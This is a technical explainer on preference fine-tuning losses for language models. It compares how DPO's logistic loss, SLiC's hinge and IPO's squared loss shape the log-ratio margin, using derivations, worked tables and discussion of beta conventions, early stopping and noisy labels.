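# Target margins versus unbounded margins in preference fine-tuning

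## What is a preference margin, and which losses bound it?

After a language model has learned to predict text in pretraining, preference fine-tuning changes which of the many plausible responses to a prompt it tends to produce. The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator (a person, or sometimes another model) judged to be better. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected." Comparisons are easier to collect than scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 may still be sure which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

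The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network meant to score chosen responses above rejected ones, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with a single supervised loss on the pairs, known as DPO. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that practitioners took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted a lot of similar research. Other losses on the same kind of data appeared alongside DPO, and they differ in how far they push the two responses in a pair apart.

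### From preferences to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from a model of how annotators choose, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. If the reward of y₁ is higher by 2, y₁ is preferred about 88% of the time, and no finite difference brings this to 100%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

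The next ingredient is the objective that RLHF maximizes. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the frozen copy from which fine-tuning starts. The objective is

average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was fitted on, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

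This objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. A large β keeps it close to the reference, while a β near zero concentrates the probability on the highest-reward responses. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, but it is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response.

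DPO gets around Z(x) by using the equation in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from their difference, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but the difference. Substituting the model in training for π_r, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response y_w beats the rejected response y_l, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

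−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability of a response and the reference model's. The language model therefore also serves as a reward model. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

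### The log-ratio gap and the margin

Take β out of the expression above and what remains is the log-ratio gap, ρ:

ρ = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

The gap ρ is how much more the log-probability of the chosen response has risen relative to the reference model than that of the rejected one. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. The margin, u = βρ, is the gap multiplied by β, and it equals the difference between the two implicit rewards. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO component of the TRL training library, lists the average of u as the logged metric "rewards/margins".

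Both ρ and u measure how the trained model has changed relative to the reference model. The two models are identical before the first training step, so ρ and u are zero for every pair, even when the reference model already strongly favours one response.

Nothing in the cancellation of Z(x) depends on the logistic function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, made this the basis of a whole family of methods: take any suitable loss for fitting a reward model to pairs, put u where the reward difference stood, and the result is a loss for the language model itself. They proved that the model minimizing it is the optimal KL-regularized model for the reward function that minimizes the original loss. Three members of the family matter most:

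- logistic, log(1 + exp(−u)), the loss of DPO;
- hinge, max(0, 1 − u), the loss of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration);
- squared, (u − 1)², the loss of IPO (identity preference optimization).

All three losses come from binary classification, where they are used in logistic regression, support vector machines and least-squares regression respectively. Ideally, training would minimize the number of errors, which here are pairs with a negative margin. Each pair's contribution to that count drops from one to zero at u = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so it gives a training algorithm no direction to move in. The three losses are convex surrogates for the count. Each slopes downward at u = 0, so training starts by widening the margin with any of them.

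The logistic, hinge and squared losses differ at larger margins. The logistic loss is unbounded, since it keeps falling as the margin grows, ever more slowly, and never reaches a minimum. The hinge loss is saturating, since it reaches zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. The squared loss is regressing, since it also reaches zero at a margin of 1 but then rises again, penalizing an overshoot as much as an equal shortfall. Tang and colleagues list other classification losses that can be converted into preference losses in the same way, and these fall into the same classes. The exponential loss, exp(−u), and the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(u))², are unbounded, while the truncated quadratic loss, (max(0, 1 − u))², is saturating.

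The loss labeled "SLiC" in the three-way comparison leaves out the supervised term that the original algorithm adds to the hinge loss. Hugging Face credits the version of the hinge loss that uses reference-corrected probabilities to RSO, a later method that took the hinge itself from SLiC.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −36, so it favours the rejected response by 4 nats. After some training, the log-probabilities are −42 and −44. They have changed by −2 and −8 nats respectively, so ρ = −2 − (−8) = 6. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.8, and the margin is u = 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this margin gives a 65% probability that the chosen response is preferred.

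The margin grew even though the chosen response became less likely. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected response less likely rather than by making the chosen one more likely.

The three losses at this point are 0.44 (logistic), 0.40 (hinge) and 0.16 (squared). Their absolute sizes mean little next to one another. What matters is how each changes as the same pair moves on:

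| ρ (nats) | u at β = 0.1 | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 4.00 |

All three losses fall as the margin grows to 10 nats. Between 10 and 30 nats, the logistic loss falls further from 0.31 to 0.05, the hinge loss does not change, and the squared loss rises to four times its value at a margin of zero.

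### Why a beta of 0.1 can mean different targets

A target of u = 1 corresponds to a log-ratio gap that depends on β. The gap is 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. In the hinge and squared losses, β therefore sets the target gap, as well as the weight of the divergence penalty in the objective from which the losses are derived. The logistic loss has no target, so β does not set one there.

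IPO adds a complication, because its inventors did not write it as (u − 1)². Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked without the Bradley–Terry model, which demands an infinite reward difference whenever the labels are unanimous. They maximized the plain probability of being preferred, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ. In the loss that follows from this, each pair enters twice. Read in the order chosen–rejected, it has a target gap of 1/τ; read in the order rejected–chosen, it has a target of zero. Averaging the two squares gives

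½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + a constant,

so the compromise lies halfway, at 1/(2τ). That is where the factor of 2 comes from. The squared loss (βρ − 1)² has its minimum at 1/β, and the two targets coincide when β = 2τ. A setting of 0.1 consequently means a target of 5 nats if the number is τ and 10 nats if it is β. As factors in the odds, these are about 150 and about 22,000.

Both conventions are in use. Tang and colleagues write (βρ − 1)², and so do Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) keeps the form with 1/(2τ). A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), has (βρ − ½)², which uses the symbol β but puts the target at 1/(2β), as in the τ convention. The versions also differ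 in the constant that multiplies the squared distance from the target. For a target of 5 nats, the survey's form equals 0.01 · (ρ − 5)², the form of Tang and colleagues equals 0.04 · (ρ − 5)², and the published IPO paper, which puts a factor τ before the square, has 0.1 · (ρ − 5)². All three have the same minimum but pull ρ toward it with different strengths, which matters when a developer copies a learning rate from one paper to another or adds the loss to another loss.

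The same beta can also set different targets within a single library. In TRL, beta defaults to 0.1 for every loss. Hugging Face defines beta for the hinge loss as the reciprocal of the margin, which gives a target of 10 nats. For IPO, it defines beta as the paper's τ, which gives a target of 5. Switching from hinge to IPO without changing beta therefore halves the target. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described beta for IPO as the reciprocal of the gap too, which taken literally would also give a target of 10.

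A larger discrepancy comes from response length. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Azar and colleagues' formula uses the probability of the whole response, so it sums over tokens. But according to the older TRL documentation, which cited the paper for this, the IPO loss averages over tokens, unlike the DPO loss. The 2026 page no longer includes that statement. It lists a length-normalized version of the logistic loss as a separate option but does not specify whether IPO sums or averages, so anyone who needs to know has to check the code of the installed version.

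With τ = 0.1, the target is a total gap of 5 nats if the loss sums over tokens. If it averages over them, the target is 5 nats per token, or a total of 1,000 nats for two responses of 200 tokens each. A squared loss reduces the margin only when it exceeds the target. Training would be unlikely ever to exceed a target that large, so over the range it covers, the loss would widen margins much as an unbounded loss does. Restoring a total target of 5 nats for responses of that length would require τ = 20.

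There are still good reasons to average. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024), which Azar co-wrote, starts from the fact that these losses compare the log-likelihoods of responses directly, even though the responses differ in length. But if an IPO result is reported with "beta = 0.1" without saying whether log-likelihoods were averaged, the possible targets differ by a factor of several hundred.

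### Three meanings of generalization

Arguments for bounding the margin are mostly arguments about generalization, and the word covers three separate things in this literature.

One measure is how often the margin is positive on preference pairs held out of training. This is the accuracy of the implicit reward. A stricter measure is how often the trained model gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one, regardless of the reference model. The two can disagree. In the worked example, a gap of 3 nats would have counted as correct by the margin, even though the rejected response would still have been more probable under the model by 1 nat.

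Another measure is the quality of the model's own responses. The model responds to new prompts, and a judge compares its responses with some baseline. The result is usually reported as a win rate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether held-out ranking accuracy predicts win rate. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using all three losses and seven values of β, with GPT-4 as the judge. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no correlation between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from the larger models doing better on both measures, and it vanished within any one model size. These results cover one task and one family of small models, but they are enough to rule out treating a gain in held-out accuracy as evidence of better responses.

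The remaining meaning is behaviour on prompts or responses unlike the data. Rafailov and colleagues left it as an open question in the original DPO paper. It is harder to separate from generation quality than it looks, because training changes the responses the model generates. Zhao compares the problem to covariate shift, where a predictor is given inputs from a different distribution than the one it learned from, except that here the new distribution also depends on how hard one optimizes. In his example, annotators prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward fitted to their choices may treat length as a sign of quality, and a model optimized against it can end up writing answers that are longer than any the annotators saw, and less useful.

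## How does each loss push on the margin as training proceeds?

Gradient descent changes the model's parameters θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A preference loss L depends on θ only through the log-ratio gap ρ, so the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

∇L = (dL/dρ) · ∇ρ.

The vector ∇ρ points toward the parameter changes that would widen this pair's gap fastest. It is the same for every loss, and the choice of loss affects only the number that multiplies it. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, calculates that one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the gap ρ by about η · ‖∇ρ‖² · (−dL/dρ). The push is −dL/dρ, which widens the gap when positive and narrows it when negative.

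### The push on a single pair

Differentiating the losses gives these pushes:

- logistic: β σ(−βρ);
- hinge: β as long as ρ is below 1/β, and 0 above;
- squared: 2β(1 − βρ);
- truncated quadratic: 2β(1 − βρ) as long as ρ is below 1/β, and 0 above.

At β = 0.1 the target of the last three is 10 nats, and the pushes are as follows.

| ρ (nats) | Logistic | Hinge | Squared | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
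| −10 | 0.073 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |

(The hinge has a corner at exactly 10 nats, where any push between 0 and 0.1 would be defensible.)

The factor σ(−βρ) in the logistic push is the probability, according to the model's implicit reward, that an annotator would have preferred the rejected response. It starts at one half for every pair, and *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) proves that it then declines continuously as the margin grows. It never reaches zero, because the Bradley–Terry model never assigns a probability of exactly 100%. It falls to half its starting value at ρ = ln 3/β, which is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. This is why, as Zhao notes, a small β keeps updates active over a wider range of examples.

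The losses also differ on pairs that the model has moved in the wrong direction. The logistic push approaches β from below on these pairs, and the hinge push equals β on all of them. The squared push has no upper limit on either side of its target. At β = 0.1, it is 1.2 for a pair at −50 nats, which is six times its starting value. A pair at +50 nats is pulled back with four times the starting value.

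Comparing the sizes of the pushes across columns means little, as with the losses themselves. But the exact form of a loss matters when β changes. Kruzhilov points out that when IPO is written as (ρ − 1/(2β))², its initial push is 1/β, so lowering β makes the first updates larger. In the logistic loss, and in the squared loss as written here, lowering β makes them smaller.

A push on ρ puts equal and opposite weight on the two responses' log-probabilities, but doesn't determine which response moves. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) take the gradient with respect to raw probabilities instead. They show that the DPO gradient for the rejected response is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as large as the one for the chosen response, and that for β below 1 it goes to infinity as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. They conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected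 responses. But the ratio comes from the form of ρ, so the hinge and squared losses share it for as long as they push ρ upward. The infinity cancels in the gradient with respect to the parameters, because a given parameter change moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount. The DPO loss contributes a factor of at most β to that gradient, and the remaining factor, ∇ρ, depends on the model.

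### How fast the gap grows

Suppose the model trains on one pair and ‖∇ρ‖ stays constant. Kruzhilov integrates the logistic push over training and gets

ρ + (exp(βρ) − 1)/β = β · ‖∇ρ‖² · H,

where H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. At β = 0.1, widening the gap to 50 nats takes 56 times as much training as widening it to 10. Widening it to 100 nats takes about 8,100 times as much. At large gaps each tenfold increase in training adds only about 23 nats. "Unbounded" therefore describes the limit of infinite training, and the approach to that limit is logarithmic.

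By the same calculation, the gap under the hinge loss reaches 10 nats after 37% of the training that the logistic loss needs, and then stops growing. Under the squared loss, the gap grows more slowly as it approaches the target, and comes within 0.1 nats of it a little before the logistic loss passes 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the hinge partly because the logistic loss can be slow to converge at large margins, but this is a drawback only if one wants large margins.

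In real training, unlike in this calculation, pairs share parameters, so a step taken for one pair changes the gaps of others. In Kruzhilov's exact formula, the change in one pair's gap is a sum of the pushes from every pair in the batch, each weighted by how closely the two pairs' ∇ρ align. A pair beyond the hinge target gets no push of its own, but its gap can still grow or shrink through updates made for other pairs. The squared loss opposes this drift, while the hinge has no effect on it until the gap falls below the target again.

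### Near the reference model, smooth losses resemble IPO

All these losses start at ρ = 0, and Tang and colleagues use this to explain how they restrain the model at all, given that none of them contains an explicit KL penalty. Write the loss as f(βρ) and expand it around zero:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β · ρ + ½ f″(0) β² · ρ².

Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term rewards a wider gap. This is the preference term. The last term penalizes the square of the gap, and for f″(0) > 0 it is smallest when the trained model and the reference model agree on the pair. Completing the square turns the sum into a constant plus a multiple of (β′ρ − 1)², where

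β′ = |f″(0)/f′(0)| · β.

That is the IPO loss with β′ in place of β, so close to the reference model, every smooth loss of this kind behaves like IPO with some effective target 1/β′. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| sets the strength of the penalty relative to the preference term.

For the squared loss, the ratio is 1 and the expansion is exact. For the logistic loss, f′(0) = −½ and f″(0) = ¼, so the ratio is ½. DPO at β = 0.1 therefore starts out like IPO with a target of 20 nats, and would need β = 0.2 to start out with a target of 10. This agrees in direction with the experiments of Tang and colleagues, in which the logistic loss did best at a larger β than the squared loss.

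At β = 0.1, the resemblance lasts until the margin reaches about 10 nats. The expansion gives a logistic push of 0.05 − 0.0025ρ, which is 0.025 at 10 nats, close to the true value of 0.027. At 20 nats the expansion gives zero, but the true push is 0.012. Beyond 20 nats the expansion has the wrong sign. At 50 nats, for example, it gives a pull of 0.075, while the loss is still pushing the margin very slightly upward.

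The ratio also doesn't measure how a loss behaves far from zero. The exponential loss exp(−βρ) has a ratio of 1, the same as the squared loss, but its push never reaches zero.

The expansion fails for the hinge. The hinge is a straight line around ρ = 0, so f″(0) = 0 and the penalty term vanishes. The formula would then give an infinite effective target and no restraint. All of the hinge's restraint comes from its corner at 1/β, which the derivatives at zero don't capture.

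The squared penalty also differs from the KL penalty of the original objective. Tang and colleagues show that the KL divergence and the average of ½ρ² have the same gradient when both responses in each pair come from the model in training, but a preference loss averages over the responses in a fixed dataset. Both the KL divergence and the dataset penalty are smallest when the trained model is identical to the reference model, but reducing the penalty step by step need not reduce the divergence. In a small example built from mixtures of Gaussians, the dataset penalty had several local minima, some of them far from the reference model. The penalty directly restrains the model on responses in the dataset, and its effect on other responses is only indirect.

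### Farther out, the losses part

Beyond the range of the expansion, the effect of training depends on the tail of f. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that Azar and colleagues had used. It has three possible responses and a dataset in which the first always beats the second and the second always beats the third. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, training with any of the unbounded losses produced a model that always gave the first response. The saturating and regressing losses kept the model closer to uniform. Preferences this consistent are rare, and Tang and colleagues expect the unbounded losses to behave reasonably well on real data.

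*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO's logistic loss as a smoothed hinge with a corner at ρ = 0, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. Kruzhilov gives max(0, −ρ) as the limit of the logistic loss divided by β as β grows. In that limit, the loss is zero once the chosen response has gained any log-probability relative to the rejected one, whereas the SLiC hinge at β = 0.1 reaches zero only after a gain of 10 nats. DPO therefore widens an already positive gap only because of the smoothing.

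The truncated quadratic loss helps isolate the effect of penalizing overshoot. It differs from the squared loss only above the target, so any difference in results between the two must come from that penalty. Comparing the hinge and squared losses can't isolate this effect because they also differ below the target.

The two losses would behave the same on a single pair trained with small steps, because the gap would climb toward the 10-nat target without passing it, and the pull back down to the target would never act. They diverge only when an overly large step, or updates made for other pairs, push a gap past the target. Both losses did best at about the same β in Tang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that their shape below the target accounted for most of their behaviour there.

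Newer losses combine these elements. *SLIME* (2026), which uses no reference model, sets a soft margin past which one part of the push decays and a hard margin past which the push is exactly zero.

### What caps an unbounded loss in practice

In DPO, a gap that grows logarithmically may stop at a moderate value because training ends. Kruzhilov notes that the logistic push alone has no finite equilibrium. An apparent plateau comes from the fading push together with gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps.

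He folds these influences into one tolerance t and supposes that training on a pair effectively ends once the push falls below it. Solving βσ(−βρ) = t gives a practical ceiling of

ρ* = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1), for β above 2t.

He estimated t at about 0.0006 from runs of plain stochastic gradient descent with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the HelpSteer3 preference data. At β = 0.1, this estimate puts the ceiling near 50 nats, where the table above shows a push of 0.0007.

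According to the formula, lowering β raises the ceiling only down to β ≈ 4.6t. Below that the ceiling falls, although developers usually expect a smaller β to let the model move further from the reference. Below 2t, even the initial push of β/2 is under the tolerance, and the model hardly moves. The mean gap measured on held-out pairs followed this pattern, rising from 12 nats at β = 0.3 to 75 at β = 0.01 and 152 at β = 0.0025, then falling to 16 at β = 0.0005. The evidence supports the shape of the curve more than its height, since the mean gaps were only about a third of the predicted ceiling and t was fitted to the same runs.

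The push on the margin also depends on the optimizer. Adam and similar optimizers divide each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a constant factor such as β largely cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that this holds comfortably for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range for DPO. By the same algebra, Adam should also partly offset a slow decline in the push across the whole batch. The fading logistic push would then slow the margin's growth less than the single-pair formula suggests, and the learning-rate schedule and number of steps would do more to limit the margin.

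*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured how DPO's push on the margin weakens by tracking the average gradient coefficient over the first 4,500 training examples, for four model architectures on two preference datasets. The coefficient shrank substantially in some of the eight combinations and little in others. How much the push has weakened by the end of a run therefore depends on the model and the data as well as the loss function.

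The simplest control is the number of epochs, or passes over the data. Yan and colleagues observe that DPO typically runs for one epoch, so each pair contributes only a few updates. When they trained Baichuan2-33B for longer, its gains in ranking accuracy slowed sharply after the second epoch, which they interpret as overfitting. The slowdown is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, since accuracy also levels off when a model has learned all it can from the data.

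Stronger theoretical support for stopping early comes from ordinary logistic regression, which DPO matches exactly in one special case. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* shows that if the log-ratio of a response is a linear function of its features, plus a constant for each prompt, then the margin is linear in the parameters. DPO is then logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, starting from zero.

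Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study logistic regression with noisy labels and enough parameters to fit every training example. As training continues, the weights grow without bound and their direction converges to the one with the largest minimum margin. They prove that in this limit the expected logistic loss on new data is infinite and the predicted probabilities remain wrong. If training stops at a well-chosen time, both the loss and the probabilities approach their best possible values as the amount of data grows.

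They also compare early stopping with an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights. For any smooth convex loss, when the two methods' solutions are suitably matched, the ratio of their sizes is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. In DPO, weights of zero correspond to the reference model, so stopping early acts much like a penalty on distance from it. However, the guarantees assume normally distributed features, the right stopping time depends on the unknown true parameters, and language models are far from linear.

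A developer choosing when to stop training can't reliably infer the gap in nats from the training loss, because the loss depends only on the product βρ. Kruzhilov trained two models on the UltraFeedback preference data, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. From the first epoch on, their validation losses differed by at most 0.005, yet the KL divergence from the reference model was about three times as large at β = 0.01. Their length-corrected win rates were 49% at β = 0.01 and 62% at β = 0.02. Stopping both runs at the same loss would have capped the margin u at about the same value but left the models at very different distances from the reference.

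Early stopping also ends training for all pairs at once, however far each has moved. At β = 0.01 in the HelpSteer3 runs, the median gap on held-out pairs was 49 nats, but 5% had gaps above roughly 320. A hinge or squared loss at the same β would have given every pair a target of 100.

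## What margin does each loss settle on when labels are unanimous, divided or wrong?

A preference label records a single choice, and another annotator might have chosen differently. Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two responses, and let u be the margin in favour of that response. For a label that favours the second response, the same margin counts as −u. Given many labels, and a model that can set this margin independently of all others, training minimizes

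p · f(u) + (1 − p) · f(−u).

### The best margin for a divided pair

For the logistic loss, the derivative of this expression is σ(u) − p, which is zero when the model's implied probability equals the true one, at u = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p. For the squared loss, the derivative is 2(u − (2p − 1)), so the best margin is 2p − 1. For the hinge with p above one half, the expression falls until u = 1. Beyond that, labels for the first response add no loss and labels for the second add a growing loss, so the expression rises and the minimum is at exactly 1 for every such p.

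| p | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

A model therefore learns log-odds from the logistic loss, a score that is linear in p from the squared loss, and only which response the majority prefers from the hinge loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ranking accuracy requires only the majority preference. But the margin also determines how far the model moves from the reference. At β = 0.1, when annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, the hinge loss produces a gap of 10 nats, the logistic loss 4 and the squared loss 2. These gaps change the odds between the two responses by factors of about 22,000, 58 and 7.

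Although the logistic loss puts no upper limit on the margin, it settles on a smaller one than the hinge loss does whenever label agreement on a pair is below 73%. The squared loss settles on a smaller margin still, never more than half the logistic one.

The less common losses follow the same patterns. The Savage loss is minimized when the margin equals the log-odds, and the exponential loss when it equals half the log-odds. The truncated quadratic loss is minimized at the same margin as the squared loss for p below 1, but at p = 1 any margin of 1 or more minimizes it.

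No model can set every margin independently, because each margin is a difference between two implicit rewards. The margin of A over C has to equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Under the logistic loss, the best margins for those two pairs add up to 4.4, which corresponds to A beating C 98.8% of the time, exactly the right rate if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Under the squared loss, they add up to 1.6, which is more than the best margin for even a unanimous pair, so the model can't fit all three pairs exactly. Tang and colleagues note that the squared loss instead gives each response a reward that is, up to a constant, a linear function of how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative.

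### The argument for IPO

Azar and colleagues built their case against log-odds on a general objective:

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)), minus τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is sampled from the model being trained, y′ is sampled from a fixed distribution of comparison responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The solution has the same form as the RLHF solution, with β replaced by τ and the reward replaced by g(y), the average of Ψ over y′. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, g(y) is the reward minus a constant, so this objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO.

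The first objection to log-odds is that they give small gains near certainty as much weight as large gains near indifference. Raising a response's win probability p from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. The more serious objection is that the log-odds are infinite when p = 1, and remain infinite when divided by τ. The best model therefore gives the losing response zero probability, however heavily τ weights the KL penalty.

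IPO sets Ψ(q) = q. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(y)/τ can differ between two responses by at most 1/τ, and the penalty always has some effect. With two responses, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99.3% at τ = 0.1 and 62% at τ = 1, while DPO gives it 100% for every τ.

They then trained models on sampled labels in a three-armed bandit with responses a, b and c, a problem that Tang and colleagues later reused. The dataset held one label for each pair, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The model had one parameter per response and started from uniform probabilities. They repeated the training with ten random seeds. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to a at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near uniform when τ was large.

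The IPO solution is a least-squares fit. The gaps between a and b and between b and c are each two thirds of the target, and the gap between a and c is four thirds. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 45%, 32% and 23%. Even here, the gap between a and c exceeds the target, because it must equal the sum of the other two.

The only other result of labelling each pair once is a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Azar and colleagues mention this case but concentrate on the ordering. The margins around a cycle must sum to zero, and both the logistic and the squared loss are smallest at uniform probabilities. Each pair taken alone is still unanimous, but the labels conflict with each other, so DPO has a finite solution.

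DPO also drives a response's probability to zero if it has lost at least one comparison and won none. Azar and colleagues consider this the more common problem in real data, where most responses appear in few comparisons. Their example involves a response c that never wins, but the dataset they print for it contains only comparisons between a and b. These would produce no gradient on c under either loss, so the effect they report requires at least one comparison that c lost.

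### One label always looks unanimous

Few real preferences are unanimous, but the best logistic margin is infinite whenever the labels collected for a pair all agree. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair whose true preference probability is p = 0.8. With a single label, the observed frequency is either 100% or 0%, so the best margin is infinite, and one time in five it favors the wrong response. More labels help slowly, since five annotators would still all agree about a third of the time.

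The squared loss also loses information when a pair has only one label. Its best margin for p = 0.8 is 0.6, but with one label it is 1, the same as for a unanimous pair. This error is finite, unlike that of the logistic loss.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved the corresponding result for a whole dataset. They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Every minimizer of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every training pair, for any β above zero. A larger β can slow the gap's growth, but the gap still grows without limit. They consider the assumptions more realistic than they look, because most preference datasets have one or a few labels per pair and language models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

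RLHF also fits a reward model to such labels, with the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits and gives finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### What keeps real margins finite

The proof's weak point is its assumption that each response has a separate parameter. A real language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so two similar pairs with opposite labels pull those parameters in opposite directions. If the model can't distinguish the pairs, they act like one pair with two labels, and the margin that minimizes the logistic loss is finite. When a quarter of the labels on such pairs go against the majority, that margin is (log 3)/β, or about 11 nats at β = 0.1, which is close to where the hinge loss settles.

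A noise rate of one quarter is realistic. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, are noise. But a large model may be able to tell the conflicting pairs apart and fit each label separately, which makes the optimal margin infinite again. How much the conflicts protect against this depends on the model's capacity and the number of training passes over the data.

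Sharing parameters also has a drawback, because the model has to compromise between pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, data is unlimited and optimization is exact. Even then, a restricted model may learn the desired preference, learn the opposite one or not move at all, depending on how often annotators compared each pair. The margins in such a case are finite, but they depend on how the pairs were sampled as well as on the preferences.

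Early stopping is the remaining safeguard against the overfitting that Azar and colleagues describe, and they accept that it can curb it. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so knowing that the optimal margin is infinite doesn't help much in predicting the margin after one epoch. Azar and colleagues show that DPO's β can't be relied on to limit the margin by itself, but they don't settle whether the limits that come from the data and the training schedule are good ones.

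### When some labels are wrong

If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, regardless of the pair's content, a response that annotators truly prefer with probability p wins a fraction p + (1 − 2p)ε of the recorded comparisons. *ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO's optimal preference probability shifts by the same (1 − 2p)ε, an error of size 2ε · |p − ½|. This error is largest for unanimous pairs and zero for evenly divided ones.

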